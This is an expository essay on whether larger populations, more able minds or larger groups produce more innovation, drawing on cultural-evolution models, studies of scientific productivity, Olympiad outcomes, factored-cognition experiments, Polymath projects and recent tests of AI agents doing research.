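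Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii thus had about 250 times as many people but only 5.5 times as many kinds of tools, an elasticity of about 0.3. The number of kinds is only a rough measure of what a society can achieve, but by this measure returns to population were positive and strongly diminishing.

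Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar relation between population size and tools for getting food among 40 societies of small-scale farmers and herders. Differences in population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of these tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts, both on logarithmic scales. The relation remained when they allowed for the risk that food supplies would fail.

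Studies of hunter-gatherers suggest otherwise. Vaesen and colleagues identified eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study and the one on food producers supported an effect of population. The other six did not, and in four of them toolkits varied only with environmental risk. Where a failed hunt can mean starvation, people have a strong reason to make elaborate and reliable weapons. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, a 2012 paper by the anthropologist Dwight Read, gives the example of Inuit groups of a few hundred people who kept some very complex tools.

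Henrich, Boyd, Kline and others replied to Vaesen and colleagues in 2016 that the theory depends on how many people share knowledge, not on census size, and that a band of 300 that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a pool of many thousands. Kline and Boyd had already pointed out that earlier studies of continental groups had no data on contact. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any small group with complex tools can be called well connected unless someone measures contact independently. Kline and Boyd had only a coarse measure of it.

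### Who copies whom?

The theoretical dispute is largely about how people learn. In traditional societies, children learn many skills from their parents, not from the best expert in the region. Vaesen and colleagues report that when simulated people copy only a parent, or copy whatever is most common, larger populations are no more skilled than smaller ones. When they copy people at random, population size affects skill only within a certain range of sizes.

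Henrich had considered the case where people copy the best expert some of the time and their parents otherwise. Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical population stays exactly the same. His result is compatible with the simulations because it requires at least some learners to seek out exceptional people. Field studies differ on how often learners do this.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a population might compensate for losing its best craftspeople by practising more. It equates complexity with being hard to copy, but complexity can be defined in other ways. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) defined it by how much a tool's parts depend on one another, and found that population then mattered much less.

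Laboratory experiments have also given conflicting results on whether larger groups do better. Derex and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, put 366 people into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then watch and copy one another. Larger groups were better at keeping the knowledge they started with and improved it more often. *Complexity and technological evolution* notes that the experiment tested whether groups maintain a simple or a complex technology, not whether technology grows more complex over time.

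In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay and colleagues (2019) had successive "generations" of participants build paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Those who saw more planes had better ones available to copy. Yet among these groups, flight distance improved over the generations only when each person saw one predecessor's work, and that improvement was about the same as for people working alone. Fay and colleagues suggest that seeing several designs at once overloaded participants' memory. Chu and Evans gave a similar explanation for large scientific fields. A larger population helps only if learners can find its best work and have the attention to study it.

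### Do larger cities invent more per person?

Modern cities offer a comparison among populations that are not isolated. The physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues reported in 2007 that new patents in US metropolitan areas rose with population with an elasticity of about 1.27, and private research jobs with an elasticity of about 1.34, so a city twice as large had about 2.4 times the patents and 2.5 times the research jobs. The economist Simon Kuznets, whom Kremer cites, argued in 1960 that larger populations make each person more inventive by allowing closer intellectual contact and more specialisation.

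The two elasticities suggest instead that large cities have more patents per resident because a larger share of their residents do research. If research jobs rise slightly faster with city population than patents do, researchers in larger cities produce no more patents each.

Some of this is sorting, since ambitious engineers move to large cities and companies place their laboratories there. Sorting can raise invention in one city by lowering it in another, so it could not raise invention in every city if all the cities in a country doubled in size. But sorting does not seem to explain everything. The economist Enrico Moretti (2021) followed about 110,000 US inventors and found that they patented more after moving to cities with more inventors in their own field. That is an effect of having many specialists nearby, not of having a large population as such.

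The elasticities also depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. A narrow boundary may include a central laboratory but leave out the suburbs where its staff live. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) drew thousands of alternative sets of boundaries for cities in England and Wales. Most of the measures they examined rose in proportion to population whichever boundaries they used. The elasticities of the others varied considerably with the boundaries.

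### Population, contact, trade and institutions

Population size has its clearest effect where ideas cannot travel. Where they can, a small country can use inventions from everywhere. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich though it invented little of the technology it uses. Contact gave even prehistoric societies more technology than their own numbers would have allowed. Britain fell behind technologically after the sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC. Immigrants then brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, so Britain did not need a population large enough to invent either.

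In Henrich's model, contact and population both increase the number of people a learner can choose to copy. Trade also allows people to specialise. A village that buys its pots can spend more time on boats. Vaesen and colleagues observe that specialisation can make a society's tools more complex even though it leaves fewer people practising each craft. Larger societies tend to be more specialised, and neither of the two supportive toolkit comparisons accounted for this. Their results may reflect the benefits of dividing up work rather than of having more people to copy.

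Institutions affect how much each person contributes. Kremer expects population to dominate only over very long periods, in which other influences average out. Between countries, or over a few centuries, research per person often varies more than population does. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, simulated the effects of population and institutions together. As in Kremer's model, more people produced more ideas and ideas supported more people, but the most important factor in the transition to modern growth was arguably a rise in the share of output paid to inventors.

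## How much more does a more able mind achieve?

In Henrich's model, a large population can keep skills that a small one loses, even if its members are no more intelligent. But ability also differs between species and between people. Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, and some researchers publish far more than colleagues with the same training.

### Why did human brains grow?

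Yudkowsky draws much of his evidence for large returns to intelligence from human evolution. He begins with the fact that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Natural selection favors animals that use energy where it most increases reproduction, so over time an extra calorie used by the brain should come to add about as much to reproduction as one used by the immune system or any other part of the body.

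Now suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that the same thinking takes only 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking would help little, the animal does best with a smaller brain and can use the saved energy elsewhere. Similarly, someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting after buying more efficient bulbs.

Brains in the human line grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that more thinking still brought substantial gains in survival and reproduction. Economists call the equivalent pattern in markets the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

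He also argues from the fossil record that equal gains in intelligence don't each require multiplying the hardware. Our ancestors did not need brains a hundred times larger to become human, although their brains' wiring also improved.

Yudkowsky also argues from the timing of human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If progress had become ten times as hard, the later step should have taken much longer. He acknowledges that the steps may not have been equally large, and that competition between humans probably came to depend more on intelligence.

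But he argues that the mathematics of evolution limits how much the benefit of each mutation can have declined. A mutation that increases an animal's expected offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/*s* generations in a population of N. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading, which would take about 1,800 generations. A mutation with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance, and would take about 18,000 generations. If the advantages of improving the brain had become tiny, its evolution would have almost stopped.

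### What the growth of the brain leaves open

Yudkowsky concedes that the fourfold growth says very little about how much a larger brain with the same wiring would achieve. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the amount of thinking an animal does equals the size of its brain multiplied by the efficiency of its wiring, and every unit of brain costs the same. If reproductive success has an elasticity of *a* to thinking, with *a* below 1, the best brain size is proportional to

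efficiency^(a/(1−a))

The table shows what happens to the best brain size when wiring becomes four times as efficient.

| How reproductive success depends on thinking | Best brain size afterwards |
|---|---|
| More thinking adds nothing beyond a fixed amount | A quarter as large |
| It rises with the logarithm of thinking | Unchanged |
| Elasticity of 0.25 | 1.6 times as large |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 4 times as large |

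On these assumptions, the growth of the brain is evidence against returns as poor as logarithmic ones, but it doesn't show that returns were constant or increasing. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the amount of thinking raises reproductive success by only 41%, and the brain still quadruples in size.

Brains can also grow because they become easier to feed. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has proposed that cooking gave early humans more energy from the same food. If supporting a unit of brain came to take a quarter as much food, the best brain size would quadruple, even if returns were logarithmic and wiring did not improve.

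Brains stop evolving to be larger when the disadvantages of a further increase in size equal its benefits. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, so the benefits of extra size had probably stopped exceeding the disadvantages. One possible disadvantage is a more difficult childbirth, since a baby's head must pass through the birth canal. A much larger brain might therefore think far better and still fail to evolve. But Yudkowsky doubts that humans are right at the limit set by childbirth, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived giving birth to them.

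Reproductive success is also a poor measure of research output. It can understate the benefits of intelligence, since the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many of his colleagues considered the most intelligent person they had met, had only one child. But if people prefer the cleverest available mate, someone only slightly cleverer than a rival may have many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that such competition would exaggerate the benefits of intelligence, because being slightly cleverer than a rival does not make a scientific problem easier.

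### Individual brains or shared knowledge?

The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated these questions with Yudkowsky at length, attributes much of the human advantage to culture. Humans can build on what others have learned, and there are many more humans than chimpanzees. The Moon landing drew on centuries of work by millions of people, so judging a single human brain by it greatly overstates what that brain can do.

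Learning to share knowledge may also have been a one-time gain. Yudkowsky sets out the argument with a population in which nobody can pass on knowledge. If people became able to pass on 1% of what they know, discoveries would start to accumulate, and this might multiply the population's achievements by more than a later rise from 1% to 99% would. If so, an even more intelligent species would have a much smaller advantage over humans than humans have over chimpanzees.

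He replies that culture needs able individuals. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also notes that printing brought large gains long after speech and writing, so humans had not yet exhausted the benefits of sharing knowledge.

Printing is evidence that better communication can keep producing gains, but it provides little evidence about the effect of better brains. If achievement depends on intelligence multiplied by the ability to share knowledge, a species lacking either would achieve nothing, and achievement can't be divided into a part due to each. Humans and chimpanzees differ in both, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

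### Why do some researchers publish so much more?

Comparisons between researchers avoid part of this problem, because colleagues can read the same journals and use similar equipment. William Shockley, a physicist who shared the Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics, compared scientists' publication rates in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others.

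Scientific productivity varies more from person to person than most human abilities. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) uses Shockley's data to describe a typical laboratory, where more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote most of the papers. By comparison, the winner of the 100-metre final at the 2016 Olympics finished less than 1% faster than the runner-up.

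Shockley found that output followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output forms a bell curve, so most people publish little and a few publish a great deal. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter in the textbook *The Science of Science*, shows that the same kind of distribution fits more than three million authors of scientific and technical papers from 1969 to 2004.

To explain the curve, Shockley suggested that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper:

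1. find a good problem
2. make progress on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper
8. make the changes a journal asks for

If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

A researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight hurdles publishes about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). A single weakness can cancel most of this advantage. Someone who is 50% better at seven hurdles but only a tenth as good at the eighth publishes 1.7 times as much.

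In this model, output rises in proportion to any one skill, but a 1% improvement in every skill raises it by about 8%. Returns therefore increase steeply when all the skills improve by the same proportion.

How often one person is better at everything depends on how correlated the skills are. Suppose that someone one standard deviation above average in a skill, a level that about one person in six reaches, is 50% better at it than the typical researcher. If the eight skills are independent, only about one person in 2.5 million reaches that level in all of them, and a researcher one standard deviation above average in overall output publishes about 3.1 times as much as a typical one. If a single general ability determines all eight, a researcher one standard deviation above average in overall output publishes about 26 times as much. Output follows a lognormal curve in both cases, so the shape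 of the curve is not evidence of how much general ability contributes.

*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an essay by an ecologist, describes another of Shockley's explanations, that thinking power is itself multiplicative because ideas combine. For example, a person who can keep five ideas in mind can form ten different groups of three, while someone who can keep six in mind can form twenty, so remembering one more idea doubles the number of possible combinations.

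Early success, rather than ability, may explain the differences in output. It can bring a researcher money, students and better colleagues, which lead to further success. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, and it can produce similarly unequal output among people who began with equal ability. Collaboration also weakens the case for the hurdle model, since a poor writer can work with a good one.

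Paper counts are a crude measure of discovery. *Productivity of a Scientist* reports that fewer than 1% of more than 15 million scientists published every year from 1996 to 2011, and that this group accounted for 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. But laboratory technicians in some fields are named on hundreds of papers without having originated the research, and a scientist can split one result into several papers.

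Pay varies much less than publication does. According to the same chapter, Shockley observed that the best-paid researchers earned at most 50–100% more than their peers. Bloom and colleagues try to use wages to adjust the number of researchers for ability, but if output differs fiftyfold and pay only twofold, wages reflect only a small part of the difference.

### What Olympiad scores predict

A better test would measure ability before a career begins. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which secondary-school students attempt six difficult problems worth seven points each. It followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, including those who never became mathematicians, so the sample was not selected for later success.

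The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. The table shows how later achievements varied with the score among participants from the same country and competition year. The last column scales the one-point estimates up to a full standard deviation.

| Later achievement | Average for all participants | One extra point | Eleven extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point | +11 percentage points |
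| Mathematical publications | About 3 | +2.6% | +33% |
| Citations | About 34 | +4.3% | +59% |
| Speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | +0.1 percentage points | +1.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points | +0.33 percentage points |

Scores predicted rare achievements more strongly than routine ones. Eleven extra points were associated with a third more publications and roughly twice the chance of speaking at the Congress, an honour reserved for leading mathematicians. Points on the hardest problems also predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

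Agarwal and Gaule found that an Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the world's top ten mathematics departments. This ratio is based on very few people. Only 145 gold medallists in the study earned a doctorate in mathematics, and fewer than a dozen participants of any kind won a Fields Medal.

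The number of Fields Medals is also fixed in advance, so no more mathematicians would win if all of them became twice as productive. A small lead over other mathematicians can therefore greatly improve someone's chance of a medal, and a mathematician who is fifty times as likely to win may not produce fifty times as much mathematics.

Olympiad scores are also an imperfect measure of ability because they reflect practice as well as innate talent, and Agarwal and Gaule do not try to separate the two. Contestants know that every problem has a solution and must find it within hours, without books or colleagues, while a research mathematician must also decide which questions to ask. A high score may itself cause later success by giving a student confidence or a place at a better university.

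Evidence from a less specialised test supports the same conclusion. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in the early 1970s, has followed several thousand people who did exceptionally well in university entrance tests at about age 13. Even within the top 1%, those with higher mathematics scores later earned more doctorates and patents. The study includes only people who had the chance to sit the test as children, a limit it shares with the Olympiad.

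### How opportunity changes the result

Agarwal and Gaule found that among Olympiad participants with the same score, those from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematical papers than those from high-income countries and received 56% fewer citations. They were also about half as likely to earn a doctorate from a top department. The gap in publications is about as large as the gap between participants whose scores differ by 13 points.

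Some participants from poorer countries may have done valuable work outside mathematics. But Agarwal and Gaule found no evidence that medallists from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic subjects or in visible jobs in industry. They estimate that participants as a group would have published 10% more if those from poorer countries had produced mathematics at the same rate as those from rich ones.

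Many able children never reach the competition. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of participants and 64% of gold medallists. Within the United States, Bell and colleagues (2019) found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-average incomes.

Unequal opportunity can bias estimates of the returns to ability in either direction. Good schools may raise both a student's test score and later output, which makes ability appear more important than it is. A talented student who cannot afford to study mathematics produces less than their ability would allow, which makes ability appear less important than it is. Comparing people from the same country removes only some of the bias, because families and schools differ within countries.

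### Beyond the human range

Within the range they cover, these studies are good evidence that more able people produce more on average and that the difference is larger for exceptional work. They cannot show whether returns are increasing, because Olympiad points have an arbitrary zero and an elasticity calculated from them would be meaningless. The same is true of the capability scores that Ho and colleagues gave AI models.

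The range of scores is also narrow. A perfect Olympiad score is only 2.4 standard deviations above the average for participants. If output rises by 33% over the first standard deviation, it may then grow by another 33% with each further one, or by the same absolute amount each time. These two curves differ by only about 6% at two standard deviations, which would be hard to detect in data as scattered as publication records. At ten standard deviations, output is about 17 times its starting level on the first curve and 4.3 times on the second. A third curve could fit the same data and stop rising at three standard deviations.

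People also have brains of much the same size and design. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, so differences in size account for about 9% of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition and disease may explain part of that link. Von Neumann produced far more than twice as much science as an average person without having a brain twice the usual size. His example shows how much minds of similar size can differ, but not what a mind with ten times the hardware or a different design could do.

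Human minds may already have passed the last important threshold. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a fictional "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind that reaches the human level can think any thought there is. The idea resembles a result in computer science, that a simple universal computer can run any program given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky objects that a person who cannot understand linear algebra could, with unlimited time and paper, simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

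He admits that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can now imagine. This is only weak evidence that greater ability would be useless, because nobody can list the technologies that humans cannot imagine.

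## Can many ordinary minds replace a more able one?

Standard models of economic growth imply that enough weaker researchers can always outdo a stronger one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT language models. If the growth models are right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford does. Tadepalli considers this implausible and traces the problem to the models' assumption about how research effort adds up.

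### Why the models imply it

Jones's equation represents total research effort as a single number, R, to which every researcher contributes in the same units. Suppose a first-year student contributes a thousandth as much as Radford. A thousand students then contribute as much as Radford, and a large enough group could do so as long as each student's contribution was above zero. Duplicated work doesn't change this comparison, because λ applies to total effort, not to the number of people.

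Tadepalli instead treats research as many different tasks, some of which a weaker researcher cannot do. Extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another. Suppose Radford would need 100 days for a project, 80 for programming and experiments that students could do and 20 for decisions that only he can make. Unlimited help from students would cut the project to 20 days at best. Without him, the students could do the programming and experiments but could not finish the project, however many there were.

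Much therefore depends on whether weaker researchers are unable to do the hard parts of research or are only slow and unreliable at them.

### When numbers help

The psychologist Ivan Steiner, who wrote about group performance in the 1960s and 1970s, classified tasks by how group members' efforts combine. His classification describes what a group could achieve if it coordinated perfectly and lost no time to communication.

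| Type of task | What decides the group's result | Example | Effect of adding ordinary members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added effort | The sum of everyone's work | Labelling 100,000 photographs | Output rises in proportion |
| Best member | The most successful attempt | Guessing a password | Someone is more likely to succeed |
| Weakest member | The least successful part | Building a rocket engine from parts that different people make | The whole is more likely to fail |

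Students can replace an expert most easily when the task needs only more effort. They do worst when the result depends on the weakest member of the group. If 100 people each make one part and each gets it right 99% of the time, all 100 parts will work only about 37% of the time.

One project can include several kinds of task. Chemists looking for a new drug can divide up the testing of thousands of compounds. They need only one compound that works, but they must then get every step of its manufacture right.

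### How many attempts does a hard problem need?

When a group needs only one success, its chance is easy to calculate. If *n* people try independently and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt (p) | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | Almost 100% |
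| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hundred people working independently, each with a 1% chance of solving a problem, are together as likely to solve it as one expert with a 63% chance. If each person's chance is zero, no number of people is enough. Before anyone succeeds, it is hard to tell a small chance from zero, because 10,000 people with a 0.01% chance each would all fail 37% of the time.

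The formula also assumes the attempts are independent. If 500 people learned the same mistaken method from the same textbook, their attempts are worth little more than one person's.

An average success rate can mislead as well. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of solving a problem in one half of a set and no chance in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but 500 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of the set, rather than the 99% expected if every problem had a 1% chance.

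A large crowd may succeed only because it includes someone exceptional, in which case it has found a more able mind rather than replaced one. About 700,000 people chosen at random have an even chance of including a person with one-in-a-million talent. A firm that runs 700,000 copies of one AI model gets no such benefit, because all the copies have the same ability.

Someone must also recognise the right answer. Suppose 500 people each have a 1% chance of solving a problem, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. On average, the checker accepts five right answers and about 25 wrong ones. Asking more people does not make an accepted answer more likely to be right, because the right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion.

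### Repeated attempts by AI models

A developer can give an AI model the same problem thousands of times, which makes these calculations easy to test. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did so in *Large Language Monkeys*, using models that are now old. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

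Many attempts by a weak model could also cost less than one by a strong model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of the faults. One attempt per fault with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%.

Brown and colleagues compared a small Llama model with one almost nine times its size, giving both the same total computing power so that the small one could make more attempts. The small model found right answers to more of the problems in three sets of mathematics questions, but the large model nearly always did better in competitive programming.

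The programming results also show how misleading an average can be. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, succeeded in 0.02% of its attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86% of them. It solved 7.1%, which suggests that a few problems were within its reach and most were not. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training, and repeated attempts cannot supply missing knowledge.

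All of these figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right. For software, automatic tests can identify the successful attempt, although Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the faults had tests that gave inconsistent results. Their mathematics word problems had no such tests. When the small Llama model made 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But users would have had to choose one answer. With the same increase in attempts, choosing the most common answer, or the one that a second model rated highest, improved the score from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

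More recent systems learn from their earlier attempts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In one, AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic scorer rates the results, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. In another, run by the company Prime Intellect, AI agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and reportedly did better than people. Both depend on a reliable score, and both resemble Henrich's model of cultural evolution, in which each generation copies the best result of the one before.

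Even when results can be scored reliably, using a better model has an advantage over making more attempts. *Scientist World* (2026) gave AI agents research tasks based on published papers. The agents outscored a reproduction of the paper's own method in 84% of attempts when they started from existing code, and in 74% when they designed a method from scratch. Scores closely followed separate ratings of research quality, with a correlation of 0.89, and the leading models did not win by spending more.

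### Can one problem be split among many people?

People who make separate attempts at a problem each have to solve all of it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed that many limited thinkers could instead solve a large problem by splitting it up. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* asks how a large group of workers with only 15 minutes each could together write a paper that substantially advances research on language. One worker might divide the question into smaller ones, others might divide those again, and the answers would pass back up until someone could combine them.

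Ought, a research organisation that tested this idea, calls it factored cognition. It requires that nobody do a large part of the work alone. Otherwise, a hundred people could match one colleague by leaving all the work to that person.

In late 2018, a team working with Ought had 103 volunteer programmers try to solve mathematical problems in relay. Each worked for ten minutes and then passed on notes and code to someone new to the problem. They spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and so could have solved at least 32 in the same 48 hours.

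This comparison is unfair to the relay, because the volunteers had little practice and spread their time thinly over many problems. But the relays also failed in ways that a single programmer might have avoided. Some players needed the whole ten minutes to read a long document of earlier ideas. In one chain of 41 people, an error in a single line of code remained to the end because nobody had time to find it. A former player recalled making the most progress when the notes ended with a clear next step that did not require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

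Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The method accepted the claim only if every step passed, so this was a weakest-member task.

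Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When others judged the full arguments, which had about four steps each, Ought's method of combining their judgments accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. However, Ought chose the rules for doing this after seeing the results, and other reasonable rules gave 55% or 59%.

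Splitting a problem into steps also helped GPT-3, an early language model. EleutherAI, a research group, reported that the model did much better on nested arithmetic when it worked out one bracket at a time.

| Levels of nesting | Right when answering directly | Right when working in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

The advantage of working in steps grew from fourfold to elevenfold as the problems became deeper, but success still fell because every step had to be right.

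### Insights that may need one mind

There are known procedures for dividing arithmetic into smaller tasks, but many research problems have no such procedure. Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's proposal because he thinks some insights require one mind to hold many parts of a problem at once. In a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he wrote that he could not see any concrete way for the whole scheme to work.

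Suppose a field has 100 relevant facts and a person can keep ten in mind. Ten people can cover all 100 if each learns a different ten, but then only 9% of the possible pairs of facts, and 0.7% of the possible groups of three, are together in one person's mind. Covering every pair would take at least 110 people, and covering every group of three would take at least 1,348. If a discovery depends on one person seeing eleven facts together, no group of these people can make it, however large.

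People get around such limits by summarising. A mathematician can use a theorem without remembering its proof, so a long argument takes up no more attention than one fact. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest where nobody can write the summary without already knowing which details matter.

Ought's film reviews included some cases like this. One review described a character's small humiliations in a paragraph that made the film sound good, although no single sentence did. In another, short quotations about "kids" and "brats" seemed to show the characters were at school. The rest of the review suggested they were immature adults, but that evidence was too scattered to quote briefly.

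Christiano has acknowledged a related problem with skills that people learn through long practice. A scientist may be able to judge a hypothesis only as a whole, and may be unable to explain the judgment in small steps. A group of people without that training would then have to develop the skill themselves.

### The Polymath projects

Mathematicians have tried sharing real research problems among many people. In 2009 Timothy Gowers started the Polymath Project, using his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns like the winning lines in many-dimensional noughts and crosses. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments and found the main ideas of a proof.

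The project showed that a group can solve a hard problem in public, with each person contributing small ideas. It was a poor test of whether ordinary mathematicians can replace exceptional ones, because Gowers and another leading participant, Terence Tao, had both won the Fields Medal. Participants could also read the whole discussion and think for as long as they liked, unlike the workers in Ought's experiments.

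A later project shows more clearly what a group can add. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath project improved parts of his argument and reduced the figure to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and Tao found much the same method independently. The Polymath group used the new method to reach 246.

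The group was good at improving a number that everyone could check, while individuals devised the new methods. But many number theorists had worked on prime gaps for decades before Zhang succeeded, so his proof may also have been the one success among many attempts.

Another project, on the Erdős discrepancy problem, stalled without a solution. Tao solved the problem in 2015 after a reader of his blog suggested that it might be related to other work he was discussing. He needed both that suggestion and a simplification that the project had found, and he saw how to combine them.

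### AI agents on unpublished research questions

AI models can already do some of the research that a first-year doctoral student would. *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026) describes two senior researchers who set aside a problem in economic theory in 2020, leaving a five-page manuscript. A first-year doctoral student later joined them and helped extend their results. A language model given the same manuscript improved on it as much as the collaboration with the student had, at least on the version of the problem that allowed a direct comparison. This is only one case, the senior researchers had already chosen and defined the problem, and there was some risk that the model would draw on the published paper.

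Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents more of the work, asking them to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built to handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. It could also delegate work to other copies of the model. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

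Kirgis and colleagues chose these judges because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer could therefore submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and wrote complete papers. Their early hypotheses resembled those the human researchers had started with. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

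The agents tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added qualifications and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days but also produced an unconvincing paper with no new contribution.

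Many more attempts might have produced a good paper. If each of the three main runs had a one-in-five chance of success, all three would fail about half the time. But someone would still have to pick out the good paper from the rest. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, but because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether these reviews would have recognised a better one. One outside reviewing program recommended accepting early drafts.

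The judges also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and their interpretation.

Earlier trial runs, in which Opus 4.8 answered without extended reasoning, produced noticeably worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect that more reasoning at each step would improve the results further, but that more time or money would make little difference.

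## Why do groups lose efficiency as they grow?

Output per person usually falls as a group grows, even when every member can do the work. People try less hard, their efforts fit together badly, they spend more time talking to one another, and newcomers take up experienced members' time. The duplication parameter λ combines these losses with those from repeated work, but they have different causes and remedies.

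### Lost effort and poor timing

Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard men pulled on a rope alone and in groups. In results published in 1913, men pulling in pairs averaged about 93% of their solo strength, and each additional man lowered the average by about seven percentage points. Men in groups of eight averaged 49%, so eight men together pulled about as hard as seven together or four separately.

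The men may have tried less hard in a group or pulled at slightly different moments. In 1979 the psychologists Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated these two causes by asking students in blindfolds and headphones to shout as loudly as they could. In real groups of six, each student made 36% as much noise as when shouting alone. Students who only believed that five others were shouting with them made 74% as much. Reduced effort therefore lowered the noise by about a quarter, and poor coordination lowered what remained by about half.

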